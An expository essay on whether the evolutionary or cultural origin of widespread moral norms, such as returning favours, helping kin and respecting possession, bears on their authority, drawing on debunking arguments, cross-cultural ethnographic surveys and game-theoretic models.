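# Does the Evolutionary or Functional Origin of a Moral Universal Bear on Its Authority?

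## What does it mean for a norm's origin to bear on its authority?

A moral universal is a moral norm that appears in all or nearly all known societies. One example is the duty to return favours. In nearly every society that anthropologists have studied, people who accept help are obliged to help in turn, and others think badly of those who never do. The usual explanation for such norms is that people who lived by them left more surviving children than people who did not, or that groups that lived by them held together better than groups that did not.

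One explanation of why people hold the norm of returning favours is that those who returned them left more descendants. It is hard to see how this could, by itself, show whether people ought to follow the norm. Yet the explanation usually affects how people see it. Some are reassured, thinking that such a useful norm must be sound. Others suspect that the sense of obligation is only a device for getting genes copied. Whether either reaction is reasonable depends on what "origin" and "authority" mean, and both words have more than one meaning.

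### Explaining a norm and justifying it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes two senses of "morality". In the empirical sense, morality is a set of facts about human beings, including that they judge how others ought to act, feel guilt and blame, and have intuitions about fairness. Scientists can look for the causes of these facts, as they do for upright posture, and people who discuss "how morality evolved" are using this sense. In the normative sense, morality is however we ought to live. Someone who asks whether morality requires large sacrifices for distant strangers means it in this sense, and the answer could be yes even if no society has yet adopted a code that requires them.

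"Moral universal" is an empirical term. An anthropologist who calls returning favours universal means that nearly all societies have the norm, whereas a philosopher would usually mean that it binds everyone. Either claim could be true without the other, since all societies could share a mistake, and a norm could bind everyone even if most societies had never thought of it.

Explaining a moral belief and justifying it are different projects, but one can affect the other. If slavery is wrong and people can discover this, then many may now believe it is wrong partly because they have seen good reasons to, and a purely biological explanation would leave this out. So the claim that evolution explains *all* of our moral beliefs rests on a philosophical assumption about whether there was any moral truth for people to discover, as well as on science.

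### Origin and function

A norm's origin is how it arose. Its function is the effect that explains why it arose or why it persists, and these effects can differ. A disposition to repay help could have spread among foragers who met the same few dozen people every day, while the norm of repaying it could survive in a city because it lets near-strangers extend each other credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that even if the capacity for moral judgment evolved because it coordinated behaviour, that would not settle what people now use it for.

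A norm's function is also distinct from the motives of the people who follow it. A woman who drives her neighbour to hospital because the neighbour once looked after her children is thinking of what she owes, not of social cohesion. The norm may even coordinate behaviour better when people sincerely believe in the obligation, whether or not that belief is true.

The claim that a norm has an evolutionary origin is also ambiguous. Neil Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* distinguishes a "capacity hypothesis", on which selection explains why humans have moral concepts at all, from a "tendency hypothesis", on which selection explains why they apply those concepts in particular ways. If only the capacity hypothesis is true, selection explains our ability to feel obliged, but something else, such as culture, reasoning or accident, explains why we feel obliged to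 return favours. An account of origins can bear on a norm's authority only if it explains that particular norm.

### The two parts of authority

A norm's authority is its claim to be followed. That claim raises an epistemic question, whether we have reason to think the norm is correct (for example, that ignoring a favour really is wrong), and a practical one, why I should obey the norm when I would rather not. Moral philosophers generally want answers to both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* attributes constructivism's appeal to its promise to explain how normative truths can be both objective and "binding and authoritative for us".

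An argument about a norm's origin can affect whether we are justified in believing the norm correct without affecting whether we have reason to follow it, and the reverse is also possible. A man may be certain that he ought to repay a friend's help and still ask why he should care. A woman with no opinion on whether reciprocity is morally correct may have excellent reasons to practise it, since her neighbours will stop helping her if she does not. If the evolutionary story showed that our convictions about favours have nothing to do with moral truth, it would cast doubt on those convictions, but the woman's reasons would be as strong as before. If selection had instead made us superb judges of right and wrong, the man could still ask why he should care. Philosophers dispute whether considerations like the neighbours' goodwill give a norm moral authority or merely give people a motive for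 going along with it.

### The genetic fallacy, and a pill

Logic textbooks teach that judging a belief by its origin is a mistake called the genetic fallacy, which would quickly end the discussion. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement 2002) dates the term to the 1920s or 1930s, when it meant confusing the history of a scientific theory with its logical structure. The term has since taken on a wider meaning, and textbooks disagree about how wide. Some definitions count any verdict based on a belief's history as fallacious, while others count only rejections.

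A stock example of an origin that doesn't discredit an idea is the chemist August Kekulé's dream of a snake devouring its own tail, which led him to believe that the benzene molecule is a ring. He later confirmed the idea by experiment. McBrayer (2018) remarks in *The Epistemology of Genealogies* that it would be silly to object at Kekulé's lecture that the idea came from a dream. The philosopher of science Maarten Boudry gives another example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry used this when other countries considered bans, but the evidence that smoking causes cancer does not depend on who first acted on it.

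In both cases, however, there is independent evidence, and Boudry argues that a belief's origin is irrelevant only where such evidence exists. If a friend says that the CIA is tapping his phone, and you learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, you will stop taking the claim seriously. His illness does not make the claim false, but his word was your only evidence, and you now know that it is unreliable on this subject.

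The dominant example in the literature on morality comes from Richard Joyce's *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). He imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and another that makes them believe he won. You have always believed that he lost, and then you discover that someone once slipped you the "lost" pill. Your belief is true, and the discovery does not show otherwise, but in a passage Sinclair quotes, Joyce holds that the discovery is enough to "place this belief on the dubious list".

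The pill undermines your belief because it has no connection to the battle. It would have produced the same belief if Napoleon had won, so the fact that you hold it is no evidence that he lost. You can easily check the belief in a history book, but it is much less clear what could provide a similar check on a moral belief. A person who begins to doubt her conviction that favours should be returned can compare it with her other moral convictions, but selection may have shaped those as well.

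### Two ways to lose a belief

Epistemologists call anything that removes or reduces a belief's justification a "defeater". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* follows the philosopher John Pollock in distinguishing rebutting from undercutting defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a belief false. For example, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, but the owner tells her that there are no sheep there. An undercutting defeater removes the grounds for a belief without giving a reason to think it false. For example, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, but the superintendent tells him that red lamps are shining on them to reveal hairline cracks. The visitor can no longer rely on how the widgets look, but they may well be red.

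News of the pill is an undercutting defeater, and evolutionary debunking arguments purport to provide one too. They hold that a moral belief loses its justification because natural selection produced it without regard to its truth. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, split these arguments into a causal claim, that natural selection significantly shaped our values, and an epistemic claim, that natural selection does not track normative truth. A critic can challenge either claim.

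McBrayer also argues that the history of a belief can undercut it only if the evidence for the belief is part of that history. Kekulé's dream caused his belief, but his evidence was the experiments, so the dream does not undercut the belief. By contrast, when a driver believes that her tank is full because the gauge reads "full", the gauge is both the cause of her belief and her evidence for it. If a friend finds that the wire to the gauge is broken, her belief is undercut. If he finds that the factory fitted the float upside down, so that an empty tank reads "full", her belief is both undercut and rebutted. If he finds that the gauge works, her belief is better supported than before.

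On this account, whether an evolutionary explanation bears on a person's belief that she ought to return favours depends largely on why she believes it. If her only ground is that failing to return them seems wrong to her, and it seems wrong because of selection, then the explanation bears directly on her evidence, as the broken wire does. If she has an argument, such as that her friend gave something up to help her and it is unfair to take the benefit and leave him worse off, the explanation may not affect it, at least until someone asks where her sense of fairness came from.

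Rebutting a belief by appeal to its origin is much harder. As Klement points out, a haphazard source gives no reason to think a belief false. A magic eight-ball, the toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right about half the time. To show that a belief is false, one needs a source that is reliably *wrong*, like the inverted float, and such sources are rare. In the moral case, one would also have to know which moral beliefs are false to establish that selection tends to produce them, and a thoroughgoing sceptic about morality cannot claim to know this. This is why most debunkers challenge the justification of moral beliefs rather than their truth.

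### What would make a norm correct?

How far an evolutionary origin could undermine a norm's authority depends on what moral truth would be, if there is any. Debunkers usually target moral realism, understood as the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. On this view, it could be wrong to ignore a favour even if everyone were happy to see favours ignored. Definitions vary, and Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, makes independence from minds part of realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) requires only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true, and treats independence as an addition made by some accounts.

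Constructivism is the view that what follows from agents' evaluative attitudes determines moral truths. In some versions, moral truths are what agents would agree to under specified conditions. In the philosopher Sharon Street's version, they are what follows from a person's own practical point of view.

Error theory holds that moral claims are assertions of fact but that none of them is true. On this view, "You ought to return favours" is a real assertion about something that does not exist, like a statement about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off.

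Dale and Saad illustrate the difference with etiquette. Nobody worries that the history of table manners debunks our beliefs about them, because our attitudes settle what good manners are, and a different history would have produced different manners. If constructivism is right, moral truth may be somewhat like this, and the origin of our attitudes is less of a threat to our moral beliefs. A realist has more to explain, because she thinks selection shaped our attitudes but the moral facts are independent of them, and she needs some account of how the two came to match. An error theorist has no match to account for and can use the evolutionary story to explain why people keep believing in obligations that do not exist.

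### Three verdicts and four norms

A norm's origin may support its authority, undermine it, or leave it unchanged. Sinclair calls those who think evolution vindicates all or part of morality optimists, and those who think it undermines morality pessimists. Others think the origin is irrelevant, just as Kekulé's dream is irrelevant to whether he was right about the structure of benzene. The answer may differ between epistemic and practical authority, and from norm to norm, so it is risky to generalize about morality as a whole.

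Since the 1970s, biologists have explained the universal practice of returning favours by reciprocal altruism, in which individuals benefit from helping those who will help them in return. Few people conclude from this that they need not return favours. Favouring kin has an equally well-known explanation in kin selection: a gene that disposes its carrier to help relatives can spread because relatives tend to carry copies of it. Most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, but the utilitarian philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer regard such partiality as a distortion that evolution has left in our moral thinking.

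Many modern readers already distrust the norm of deferring to superiors, and learning that it kept the peace or served those at the top is likely to confirm their distrust. Respecting prior possession, the rule that a thing belongs to whoever held it first, looks more like a convention for avoiding fights, and it is not obvious that any deeper moral fact makes it right or wrong.

These four norms cast doubt on any general argument from origins. If usefulness to our ancestors were enough to support a norm, it would support deference as well as gratitude. An argument that discredits norms simply because they arose by natural selection would discredit returning favours along with the rest.

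## Why are some moral norms found almost everywhere?

David Hume thought that people had esteemed qualities such as justice, courage and fidelity "in all nations and all ages", whereas John Locke thought that almost every rule of virtue had been condemned by some society. Neither had much systematic evidence. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) sought such evidence in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* to test Curry's theory of morality-as-cooperation, which holds that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the recurring problems of cooperation in human social life. Game theory distinguishes several such problems, and Curry's theory predicts that people everywhere will regard the behaviour that solves each one as morally good. The study tested this prediction for seven behaviours: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing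 disputed resources and respecting prior possession.

### Sixty societies

The evidence comes from the Human Relations Area Files, a digital archive of ethnographies. Curry and colleagues used its standard sample of 60 societies, which the archive's compilers drew at random within six regions of the world. To qualify, a society needed at least 1,200 pages of reliable description in the archive and a trained ethnographer who had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. Spreading the sample across the globe reduces the chance that two societies share a norm only because one borrowed it from the other.

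Curry and colleagues collected the paragraphs that the archive's indexers had filed under "Ethics" or "Norms", then searched for more. Their search terms for reciprocity, listed in a supplement, included "return favor", "pay debts" and "cheat". After removing duplicates, they had 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant. Agreement was moderate, with an overall Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.75 for property but only 0.14 for fairness, because the third coder had counted every kind of sharing as fairness. The three then resolved all their differences through discussion.

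Of the 962 observations of a behaviour being praised or condemned, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. An ethnographer reported that they admire open theft because it shows that the thief is not afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk describe respect for property favourably.

| Norm | Favourable paragraphs | Societies with at least one (of 60) |
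|---|---|---|
| Respecting prior possession | 218 | 54 (90%) |
| Helping kin | 214 | 47 (78%) |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 (73%) |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 43 (72%) |
| Deferring to superiors | 133 | 35 (58%) |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 (53%) |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 (15%) |

The 99.9 per cent figure is the share of recorded judgments that were favourable. The share of societies that hold the norms is a good deal lower. On a strict reading, only respect for possession has direct support from nearly every society in the sample, and the evidence for deference covers little more than half. Curry and colleagues attribute most of the gaps to thin records, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive also showed more of the norms (a correlation of 0.43). That is plausible, because few ethnographers wrote with this question in mind. But the claim that deference is universal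 then rests partly on the absence of any society known to condemn it.

The coding rules also favoured positive judgments, since the phrase "family loyalty" or "property rights" alone was enough for a coder to record one. This could inflate the number of favourable paragraphs, but it would not have hidden a society that despised family loyalty, and the coders were looking for such a society.

The categories are also broad. Curry and colleagues remark that societies varied considerably in who could own what, and that the things owned included other people. A norm of respecting possession that covers both a neighbour's canoe and a neighbour's slave is universal only when described very generally. The study also could not measure how strongly people held each norm, or which one prevailed when two conflicted, though Curry and colleagues had the impression that family came before group in some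 societies and after it in others.

### Counting words in 256 societies

Hand-coding is slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, tried to extend the survey to the rest of the archive by machine. They compiled 14 lists of English words and phrases, one for the virtue and one for the vice in each of the seven domains. They started with suggestions from themselves and five colleagues, expanded the lists with a lexical database, and removed irrelevant additions. The reciprocity list, for example, includes "give-and-take" and "kept her promise". A program then counted how many words from each list appeared in each of 9,653 paragraphs labelled "Ethics". These paragraphs contained about 1.6 million words and came from 256 societies, 196 of them new to the survey.

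The frequency of moral words varied only slightly across regions and ways of getting food. Region accounted for at most about 5.5 per cent of the variation in any domain, and the way of getting food for about 2 per cent.

The method is crude, however. When Alfano and colleagues ran it on paragraphs that the earlier study had coded by hand, it correctly predicted whether a norm was present about 80 per cent of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because any given norm was absent from most paragraphs. Human coders had found family values in 138 paragraphs, and the program flagged 110 of these and 469 others. It also found deference in 92 per cent of the societies in the original sample, while the human coders had found it in 58 per cent. Alfano and colleagues argue that the error is probably similar in the new societies, so that the true prevalence there is roughly what the hand-coding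 found in the first 60. The new data are consistent with the earlier result but give it less independent support than a sample of 256 societies suggests.

Word counts also do not distinguish praise from blame, so a paragraph in which helping one's family is good scores the same as one in which it is bad. The finding that people nearly always approve of these behaviours therefore still rests on evidence from the 60 societies.

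Spot checks found some apparent exceptions. One ethnographer reported that the Navajo expect every debt to be repaid, but another reported that they regard help as free and have no concept of a moral obligation to return it. The Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and Pashtun adults encouraged children to steal from other houses as a sign of self-reliance. Alfano and colleagues interpret these cases as conflicts between norms, in which courage or self-reliance outweighs respect for property, rather than as rejections of property. This interpretation fits the thefts better than it fits the second report on the Navajo.

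### What the critics say

*Current Anthropology* published four comments with the article by Curry and colleagues. Herbert Gintis, an economist, welcomed the findings. The other commenters accepted that people moralize cooperation but doubted that morality is only about cooperation.

The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere care about sex and the treatment of corpses, and argued that much sexual morality is an accidental result of disgust that evolved for other purposes. He also asked why people see cooperation as a duty rather than simply liking it, as they like ice cream. Rats and dogs cooperate, presumably without any notion of right and wrong. Finally, he could not tell what would falsify the theory, since some utilitarians already deny special duties to kin and some anarchists already reject deference.

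Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, also psychologists, argued that moral norms often make everyone worse off. They cited a study in which people said they would be more willing to kill one sibling to save five siblings than to kill one stranger to save five strangers, yet judged the two acts equally impermissible. If moral judgment only served cooperation among kin, the two judgments should differ. They added that people favour whichever version of a norm suits them. In one experiment, the player who had done three times as much work thought a proportional split fairer, while the other preferred an equal one.

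The philosopher David Wong suggested that morality also helps individuals order their own motives around an ideal of a worthwhile life. He worried that "cooperation" may be too vague to determine which norms suit which circumstances.

Curry and colleagues replied that theirs is a theory of morality's function. They expected strategies that evolved for cooperation to be self-serving, to work as rules rather than as calculations of the best outcome, and to misfire sometimes. They regarded utilitarians and anarchists as outliers because their survey had looked for societies with such views and found none. In response to Bloom's question about duty, they argued that moral judgments feel objective because whether something promotes cooperation is an objective matter.

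Their treatment of the remaining exceptions is less convincing. Smith and Kurzban cited the Indian prohibition on killing cows as a norm that has nothing to do with cooperation. The reply was that people may see cows as family, as markers of group identity, as deserving gratitude or as signals of status. If four of the seven categories can accommodate one food taboo, it is hard to think of a taboo that would fit none of the seven.

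Later work has made the same point about scope. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that the theory neglects the role of disgust in moral reactions. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether theory-led frameworks like this one capture the full range of moral concerns in non-Western societies. The type of data also raises doubts. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of beliefs about divine punishment, warns that research based on coded ethnographies suffers from missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes.

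These criticisms weaken the claim that morality *is* cooperation much more than the claim that nearly all societies approve of returning favours and helping kin. Only the second claim needs explaining here.

### How selection could favour helping kin

The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 how a gene for helping relatives can spread even when it costs the helper offspring. The condition, known as Hamilton's rule, is

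rB > C

where C is the cost to the helper and B the benefit to the recipient, both measured in expected offspring, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that a given gene in the helper is also in the recipient because both inherited it from the same ancestor. For full siblings r is 1/2, and for first cousins it is 1/8.

Suppose that if a woman helps a relative, she will have one fewer child on average and the relative will have three more. If the relative is her sister, rB is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds 1, so a gene that disposes her to help will spread. If the relative is her cousin, rB is 3/8 and the gene will die out. It would spread only if her help gave the cousin more than eight extra children.

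The rule explains the strength of parental love very well. It explains the *norm* of favouring kin less completely, because in many societies that norm extends to distant clan members and to in-laws, who may share no more genes with the helper than a stranger does. Something besides relatedness must account for those obligations.

### Possession and deference as ways to avoid a fight

When two animals or two people want the same thing and both fight for it, one of them gets hurt. They can avoid the fight if they follow a rule that both can apply at once, such as "whoever had it first keeps it". The biologist John Maynard Smith showed that such a rule can sustain itself.

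Suppose the resource is worth 4, an injury is worth −10, and each party to an encounter is equally likely to be the holder or the newcomer. In a population where everyone fights to keep what they hold and gives way otherwise, each gets 4 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 2. Someone who always fights does worse in this population. As a holder he gets 4 because the newcomer gives way, but as a newcomer he faces a holder who fights back, and with even odds he averages (4 − 10)/2 = −3. His overall average is 0.5. Someone who never fights also does worse. He gets nothing as a newcomer, and as a holder he settles the matter peacefully with the newcomer for an average of 2 each, so his overall average is 1.

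Nothing in this calculation favours the holder. The opposite rule, that newcomers win and holders give way, would also sustain itself if everyone followed it. In practice, holders tend to win for other reasons, for example because they often know the territory or have already put work into it. But the basic model is better at explaining why there should be *some* rule than why it should be this one.

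Deference has a similar explanation, except that the parties are unequal. If a weaker man has a one-in-five chance of winning the same fight, his expected return from fighting is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 10 = −7.2, while his return from giving way is 0. Curry and colleagues note that many species settle contests by displaying fighting ability, and that these displays often form the basis of dominance hierarchies. Both sides gain by avoiding the fight, although the stronger one also gets the prize.

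It is less clear that this explains why people regard deference as a virtue. Van Schaik and Burkart, in *The evolution of human normativity*, describe mobile foragers as egalitarian, with most men jealously preventing any one of them from becoming leader. They take this way of life to be the most representative of the conditions in which human sociality evolved. Gintis suggests that lethal weapons made foragers egalitarian, since even the strongest man can be killed in his sleep. If so, respect for chiefs may owe more to later, settled societies than to our long history as foragers. The survey grouped chiefs with parents and elders, but respect for parents and elders may be much older.

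### When returning favours pays

Helping non-relatives is harder to explain, because someone who accepts help and gives none does better than someone who helps in return. Game theorists represent the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two neighbours each decide whether to help the other. If both help, each gets R = 3. If neither does, each gets P = 1. If only one helps, the helper gets S = 0 and the other gets T = 5. Each neighbour gets more by refusing, whatever the other does, so in a single encounter both refuse and get 1 each when they could have had 3.

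Neighbours usually meet again, however. Let d be the probability, after each encounter, that there will be another. Suppose that both follow the strategy of helping until the other refuses, and never helping again after that. A person who always helps can expect

R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d).

A person who refuses gets T once and then P in every later encounter, which comes to

T + dP/(1 − d).

Helping is at least as good as refusing if R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T − dT + dP, and rearranging gives

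d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2, so cooperation can sustain itself if the neighbours are at least as likely as not to meet again. At exactly 1/2, helping and refusing are each worth 6. If d is 0.9, helping is worth 30 and refusing is worth 14. If d is 0.2, helping is worth 3.75 and refusing is worth 5.25.

The threshold depends on how people respond to a refusal. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other's last move, is more forgiving, so a cheat can alternate between refusing and helping. With these payoffs, d must be at least 2/3 to make that unprofitable. Permanent refusal is also stable at any value of d, because nobody gains by being the only one to help. Meeting the threshold therefore allows cooperation to last once it exists, but doesn't guarantee that it will arise.

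Nobody calculates d before driving a neighbour to hospital, so we still need to explain why returning favours feels like a duty. Van Schaik and Burkart attribute this to reputation. Mobile foragers lived in bands of about 25 to 50 people and depended on one another when they were sick or unlucky. Members of the band saw who helped and used this to decide whom to help in future. Anyone who weighed the risk of being caught not helping each time would eventually misjudge it, and the penalty was severe. It was therefore safer to *want* to help, they argue, and selection gave that motive the urgency we experience as a sense of duty. This may answer Bloom's question about ice cream. Some support comes from experiments in which people became more generous when something suggested they were being watched. Similar experiments with chimpanzees have found no such effect.

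### Adaptation, by-product or repeated invention

These models show that selection *could* produce the norms. Whether it did is another matter, and there are at least three accounts of how the same norms came to exist in so many places. (A fourth possibility, that they spread because groups with them outcompeted groups without them, could combine with any of these.)

According to the adaptation hypothesis, humans have psychological mechanisms that evolved for moral behaviour. In Van Schaik and Burkart's version, morality is an adaptation to hunting and gathering and consists mainly of a preference for helping others and an urge to conform. Curry and colleagues go further, suggesting that the different kinds of cooperation have separate innate mechanisms. They predict that each moral domain will be moderately heritable and have its own basis in the brain. They present this as an optional addition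 to their theory.

On the by-product hypothesis, selection favoured general abilities, such as foreseeing the consequences of actions, sympathizing with others and resenting injuries, and any creature with all of these would inevitably develop obligations. Similarly, almost anyone can learn to read, but no one supposes that humans evolved to do it. The by-product and adaptation hypotheses can be combined. Van Schaik and Burkart think that moral behaviour is an adaptation but that normativity, our habit of following and enforcing rules as such, arose automatically once our ancestors had both an urge to conform and a fear for their reputations.

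On the cultural-invention hypothesis, people in different places faced the same problems and found the same solutions. Any village whose members quarrel over fishing spots will do better with a rule about who gets which spot, and "whoever was there first" is an easy rule to think of and apply. Children then learn it from their parents. The rule can become common without a gene for respecting possession, just as basket-making can without a gene for making baskets.

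The cross-cultural surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations, because all three predict that the norms will be widespread. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that morality-as-cooperation is compatible with cooperation being produced by innate sentiments, inherited customs or deliberately constructed institutions. The explanation may well vary between norms. Adaptation is most plausible for the care of close kin, which follows Hamilton's rule in many other species. Respect for possession is also widespread among animals, though human societies may still have devised their property rules independently. Intelligent creatures capable of resentment that met the same neighbours every day might work out the strategy of returning favours on their own.

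The choice matters for any argument from origins. If the by-product or cultural-invention hypothesis is right about a norm, only Sinclair's capacity hypothesis holds for it, and selection does not explain the norm itself. This is partly why the philosophers Arnon Levy and Yair Levy doubt debunkers' evolutionary premises.

None of these explanations, though, refers to whether the norm is correct. Hamilton's rule contains a cost, a benefit and a degree of relatedness. The account of possession uses the value of a resource and the harm from an injury, and the condition for returning favours uses three payoffs and the chance of meeting again. The by-product hypothesis appeals to intelligence and emotion, and the cultural one to people who want to stop quarrelling and children who copy their parents. Van Schaik and Burkart describe their own aim as "entirely descriptive", which would fit the other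 explanations too.

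## Did competition between groups produce large-scale moral norms?

Hamilton's rule explains help between relatives, and repeated encounters explain help between neighbours. Most people in a large city are neither relatives nor neighbours, yet they generally pay their fares, wait their turn and leave other people's bicycles alone. Perhaps groups whose members dealt honestly with strangers fared better than other groups, and their norms spread as a result. Darwin had a similar idea, that a tribe whose members were always ready to help one another would defeat most other tribes. The modern version, cultural group selection, is the theory that learned norms spread because groups that hold them conquer or outlast other groups, or because other groups copy them.

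### Why kinship and reciprocity are not enough

Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, point out that kin selection builds very large societies only where one mother can have an enormous number of offspring, as a termite queen can. Humans have few close relatives. Even in present-day forager bands, most members are not close kin, and people have ties across a regional network of 500 to 2,000 people.

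Reciprocity also fails in large groups because people often can't withhold help from the cheat alone. When one of two neighbours cheats, the other can stop helping, and only the cheat suffers. In a village of a thousand that shares an irrigation ditch, someone who stops digging in protest at a shirker punishes everybody. Suppose all the villagers dig until someone misses a day, then stop for good, and each misses one day in a hundred through illness or forgetfulness. Two people would both turn up 98 per cent of the time, but a thousand would all turn up only about once in 23,000 days (a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), so the digging would stop almost at once. A more forgiving rule would survive these lapses, but it would also let shirkers go on shirking.

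Richerson and colleagues think reputation is the most plausible alternative to group selection, but they object that most versions of this account don't explain why humans use reputation so much and other animals do not.

### How selection could act on groups

Biologists have long doubted that selection between groups matters much for genes, because migrants mix the groups. A version of the condition that a trait must meet, if it helps the group but costs the individual, is

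B/C > (1 − F)/F

where B is the gain to a group's average success from having the trait, C is what the trait costs its bearer relative to others in the group, and F is the share of all the variation in the trait that lies between groups rather than within them. If F is 0.01, the benefit must be more than 99 times the cost. If F is 0.1, it need only be more than 9 times the cost.

Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009) compared genetic data with answers to the World Values Survey, a questionnaire on beliefs and attitudes. They compared neighbouring populations and found that F, the share of variation that lies between populations rather than within them, was roughly ten times larger for the answers than for the genes. The survey covers modern nations, which may not differ from one another in the same ways ancient tribes did, but the result shows that neighbours can remain culturally distinct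 even when they are genetically similar.

Conformity is one reason for this, since migrants tend to adopt the customs around them and their children nearly always do. Punishment is another. If digging takes a day's work and the neighbours fine shirkers two days' work, everyone digs. But everyone would also attend a ruinously expensive funeral rite if the fine for staying away were high enough. Boyd and Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilize almost any norm, useful or harmful, if it is easy to inflict and does serious harm to the person punished. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) found something like this when they ran the same cooperation game in 16 societies. In some, players punished generous contributors as well as those who gave little, and cooperation stayed low.

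Once a group has settled on a norm that its members enforce, no individual gains by breaking it, so competition between groups no longer has to overcome a disadvantage to those who follow it. A group can gain on its neighbours by winning wars, raising more children, attracting migrants, or being successful enough that others imitate it.

The Turkana, herders in northern Kenya, illustrate the first of these routes. Mathew and Boyd (2011) found that their cattle raids involved 315 men on average, most of them not close relatives, although the Turkana have no hierarchy that could order them to go. If a man shows cowardice, his peers at home punish him. About half of all deaths among Turkana men result from raids between ethnic groups, and 1 per cent from violence among the Turkana themselves. When Mathew and Boyd described imaginary raids to Turkana men, the men admired warriors who took animals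 from another ethnic group and condemned those who raided another Turkana territory, even though their own territory would have shared in the spoils of both. Their respect for prior possession does not extend to other ethnic groups. We would expect this pattern if the norm spread by helping the Turkana win wars, although fear of feuds at home could also produce it.

This theory has difficulty explaining moral universals because selection between groups requires groups that differ. If every society approves of returning favours, there is nothing to select. Groups without the norm may once have existed and disappeared, but there is little trace of them. It seems more likely that group competition explains only how far the norm extends and which norm prevails when two conflict. In the broad sense used by the cross-cultural surveys, a band of fifty people who return each other's favours has the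 same norm as an empire whose merchants honour debts to strangers, but only the empire's version needs an explanation beyond reciprocity.

### How fast, and how well supported

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) asked whether the process could work quickly enough to matter, and used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how often groups disappear. A group can disappear without everyone dying, since the survivors of a defeat often join the winners. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* gives their estimate as 10 per cent of clans every 25 years. At this rate, about 12 per cent of clans would last 500 years and fewer than 2 per cent would last 1,000. Soltis and colleagues estimated that a norm that benefited its group would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most of the groups in a region.

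Competition through war is fast enough to have shaped the societies that grew up after farming began, some 10,000 years ago, but too slow to explain changes such as the spread of votes for women, which took less than a century in most of the world. Imitation could be much faster, since a group can copy its neighbour without a war.

Researchers seldom observe a norm passing from one group to another. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* recommends looking at which groups adopt a practice, and illustrates why practices may spread in different ways. Lobstermen can copy a radio antenna they see on a rival gang's boat, but they cannot see a good system of bookkeeping, so it might spread only because gangs without one fail.

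Some critics accept that groups compete but doubt the rest of the mechanism. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, questions whether conformity or an indiscriminate urge to punish rule-breakers keeps groups different. He reads the evidence as showing that people evaluate norms and reshape them in their own interest where they can. Because a person's fortunes often depend on the group's, particularly in wartime, these norms often benefit the group as well. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has a more basic objection, which *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025) summarizes. People learn from many others and from their own experience, so a custom has no clear parent as an organism does, and selection cannot easily accumulate improvements without lineages. This objection is strongest against selection among the habits of individuals, because an institution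 such as a clan council or a legal code has a more traceable descent.

### Gods who watch

Ara Norenzayan, Joseph Henrich and colleagues have applied cultural group selection to religion. They argue that belief in gods who watch people and punish wrongdoing makes believers more honest with strangers of the same faith. On their account, reciprocity is hard to enforce in large groups because neighbours cannot see all cheating, but believers expect a god to see and punish it. Groups with these beliefs could grow larger and outcompete others, and the beliefs would spread with them.

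Purzycki and colleagues (2016) tested the first step with a game in which players could cheat undetected. Each player had 30 coins, two cups and a die with two colours. Before each roll, the player silently chose a cup. If one colour came up, the coin was supposed to go into that cup, and otherwise into the other. An honest player would put about 15 coins in each. In one version, one cup was for the player and the other for a distant stranger of the same religion. In another, the cups were for a local believer and a distant one. The *Cross-cultural dataset for the evolution of religion and morality project* lists 591 participants at eight sites, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, villagers in Fiji and townspeople in Siberia. Players who rated their god as more punishing and better informed about human conduct gave more coins to the distant stranger.

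Lang and colleagues (2019) extended the work to 2,228 people in 15 societies. Belief in a watchful, punishing god was again associated with less favouritism towards local people and more sharing with distant fellow believers. Its association with how people treated members of other religions varied from place to place. Even if the hypothesis is right, then, belief in such gods led people to treat distant fellow believers more fairly but did not reliably extend that fairness to people of other religions.

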